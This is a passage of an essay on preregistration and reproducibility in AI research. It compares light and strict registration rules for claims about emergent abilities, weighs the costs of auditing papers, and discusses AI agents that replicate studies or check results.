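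Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue more broadly that reproducibility should be treated as a tool of AI governance. They worry that policymakers cannot separate reliable findings from noise, and that companies can exploit the confusion to shape regulation in their favor. The number of computing publications also grew from about 476,000 in 2019 to 819,000 in 2024. They recommend preregistration, larger samples and the publication of negative results, and want governments to demand these standards.

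Their main warning comes from economics. A 2010 paper reported that economic growth falls sharply once a country's debt passes a certain level, and supporters of austerity cited it. Other economists later found missing data and calculation errors. The episode is a good reason to check research before basing policy on it. It is a weak argument for preregistration in particular, because a registered plan would not have corrected the arithmetic, though sharing the data and calculations earlier might have.

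Their proposal on sample sizes is more directly useful for emergence claims. They suggest that publicly funded computing centres give researchers access to the processors they need for statistically sound experiments. A funder could go further and pay for 20 runs at each of the two model sizes around a reported jump, on condition that the researchers register the threshold first. Funders are well placed to require this because they pay before the results exist, and the grant application already gives them a dated copy of the researchers' plan.

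In the United States, a 2025 executive order set out nine principles of "Gold Standard Science", which include falsifiable hypotheses and the acceptance of negative results. The health department updated its scientific integrity policy in 2026 to incorporate several principles (HHS, 2026). These principles are too general to specify which result would refute a particular claim. To put them into practice, a government has to require each study it funds to state in advance which result would refute its claim, and have people with no stake in the answer judge whether that result occurred.

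### Secrecy, speed and the cost of checking

Commercial secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because a company can publish a hash of its plan without revealing the plan. Some company researchers also register predictions and report when they fail. One example is *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026), a study from Honda's research institute in Japan. It predicted that a group of 32 AI agents discussing a disputed claim would never settle on the wrong answer if agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the 31 others' messages, however many agents started out wrong. In 1,414 test discussions, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point. Fukushima reports the failure in the abstract and traces it to the wording of the claims. However, no product depended on the outcome, and a company may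 be less candid when one does.

The expense of a large training run is a reason to require less replication, but not a reason to skip the criterion. Writing down a threshold takes no computing time, and it is most valuable when nobody can afford a second run.

Delay is a more serious problem. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said preregistration made projects longer and more stressful, though on the whole they recommended it. Reviewing a plan adds weeks, during which a competitor may publish or a newer model may make the question obsolete. Developers also test models under deadline pressure, which is why one of STREAM's other criteria covers how long the safety team had to consider the results before release.

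Then somebody has to compare the paper with the plan. If this took half an hour per paper, checking all 27,000 submissions to NeurIPS would take 13,500 hours. Spending 20 hours on each paper that made important emergence claims, and skipping the rest, would take 5,400 hours if those papers were 1% of submissions. Randomly auditing one paper in ten, at half an hour each, would take 1,350 hours, and an author of ten papers would have a 65% chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.9^10).

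AI agents make it easier both to replicate studies and to register large numbers of plans. Lu's agent surveyed the literature, wrote the registrations, ran the experiments and delivered the verdicts with only occasional supervision, and the experiments took about 4.4 hours of computing in total. A similar agent could replicate other people's small studies almost as easily, and the new NeurIPS track explicitly invites work on automated replication. But an agent could also register a thousand plans overnight, so registries will need to report how many plans lie behind each published success. A bare registration will be weaker evidence than it was when a person had to write each one.

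AI agents could also do some of the checking. A coding agent compared every claim in a draft of Modgil's paper with the stored results. But the same agent had written and run the code for the experiments, so it was partly checking its own work. An independent check would use a different system and have a person resolve disagreements.

### A light rule and a strict one

A rule strict enough for the most important claims would be too burdensome for other research, so the two rules below are a proposal for treating the two separately.

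| | Light rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| What authors do | Name one result that would make them withdraw or narrow the main claim | Submit the whole plan for review before the data exist, and have a second team repeat the test |
| Proof of timing | A registry entry, or a commit with an outside timestamp | The review record, plus test data or models that the authors could not have used earlier |
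| Extra cost | An hour or two | Weeks of review and at least one more set of experiments |
| Suitable claims | New observations, studies of small models, and ideas for others to test | Claims that support a release decision, a safety threshold, a regulation or a large investment |

A conference could introduce the light rule by asking on its checklist whether authors named in advance a result that would count against their claim, and where readers can find the dated record. As with error bars, "no" should be an acceptable answer, because much good research is exploratory. Authors could still name a result that would never happen, but the question would prompt reviewers to consider that choice, which they now have no reason to do.

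The original report of grokking would have needed only the light rule, because the networks were small and other laboratories could soon test the claim. A claim can begin under the light rule and move to the strict one when someone wants to rely on it. The claim that large models gain abilities unpredictably reached that point once people used it to argue about what the next generation of models might do.

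For dangerous abilities, whether a claim asserts or denies the ability matters as much as the claim's importance. If early tests suggest that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer should warn the authorities immediately, without waiting for a reviewed plan. The strict rule, which requires such a plan first, applies when the developer wants to justify a release by claiming that the model cannot provide this help.
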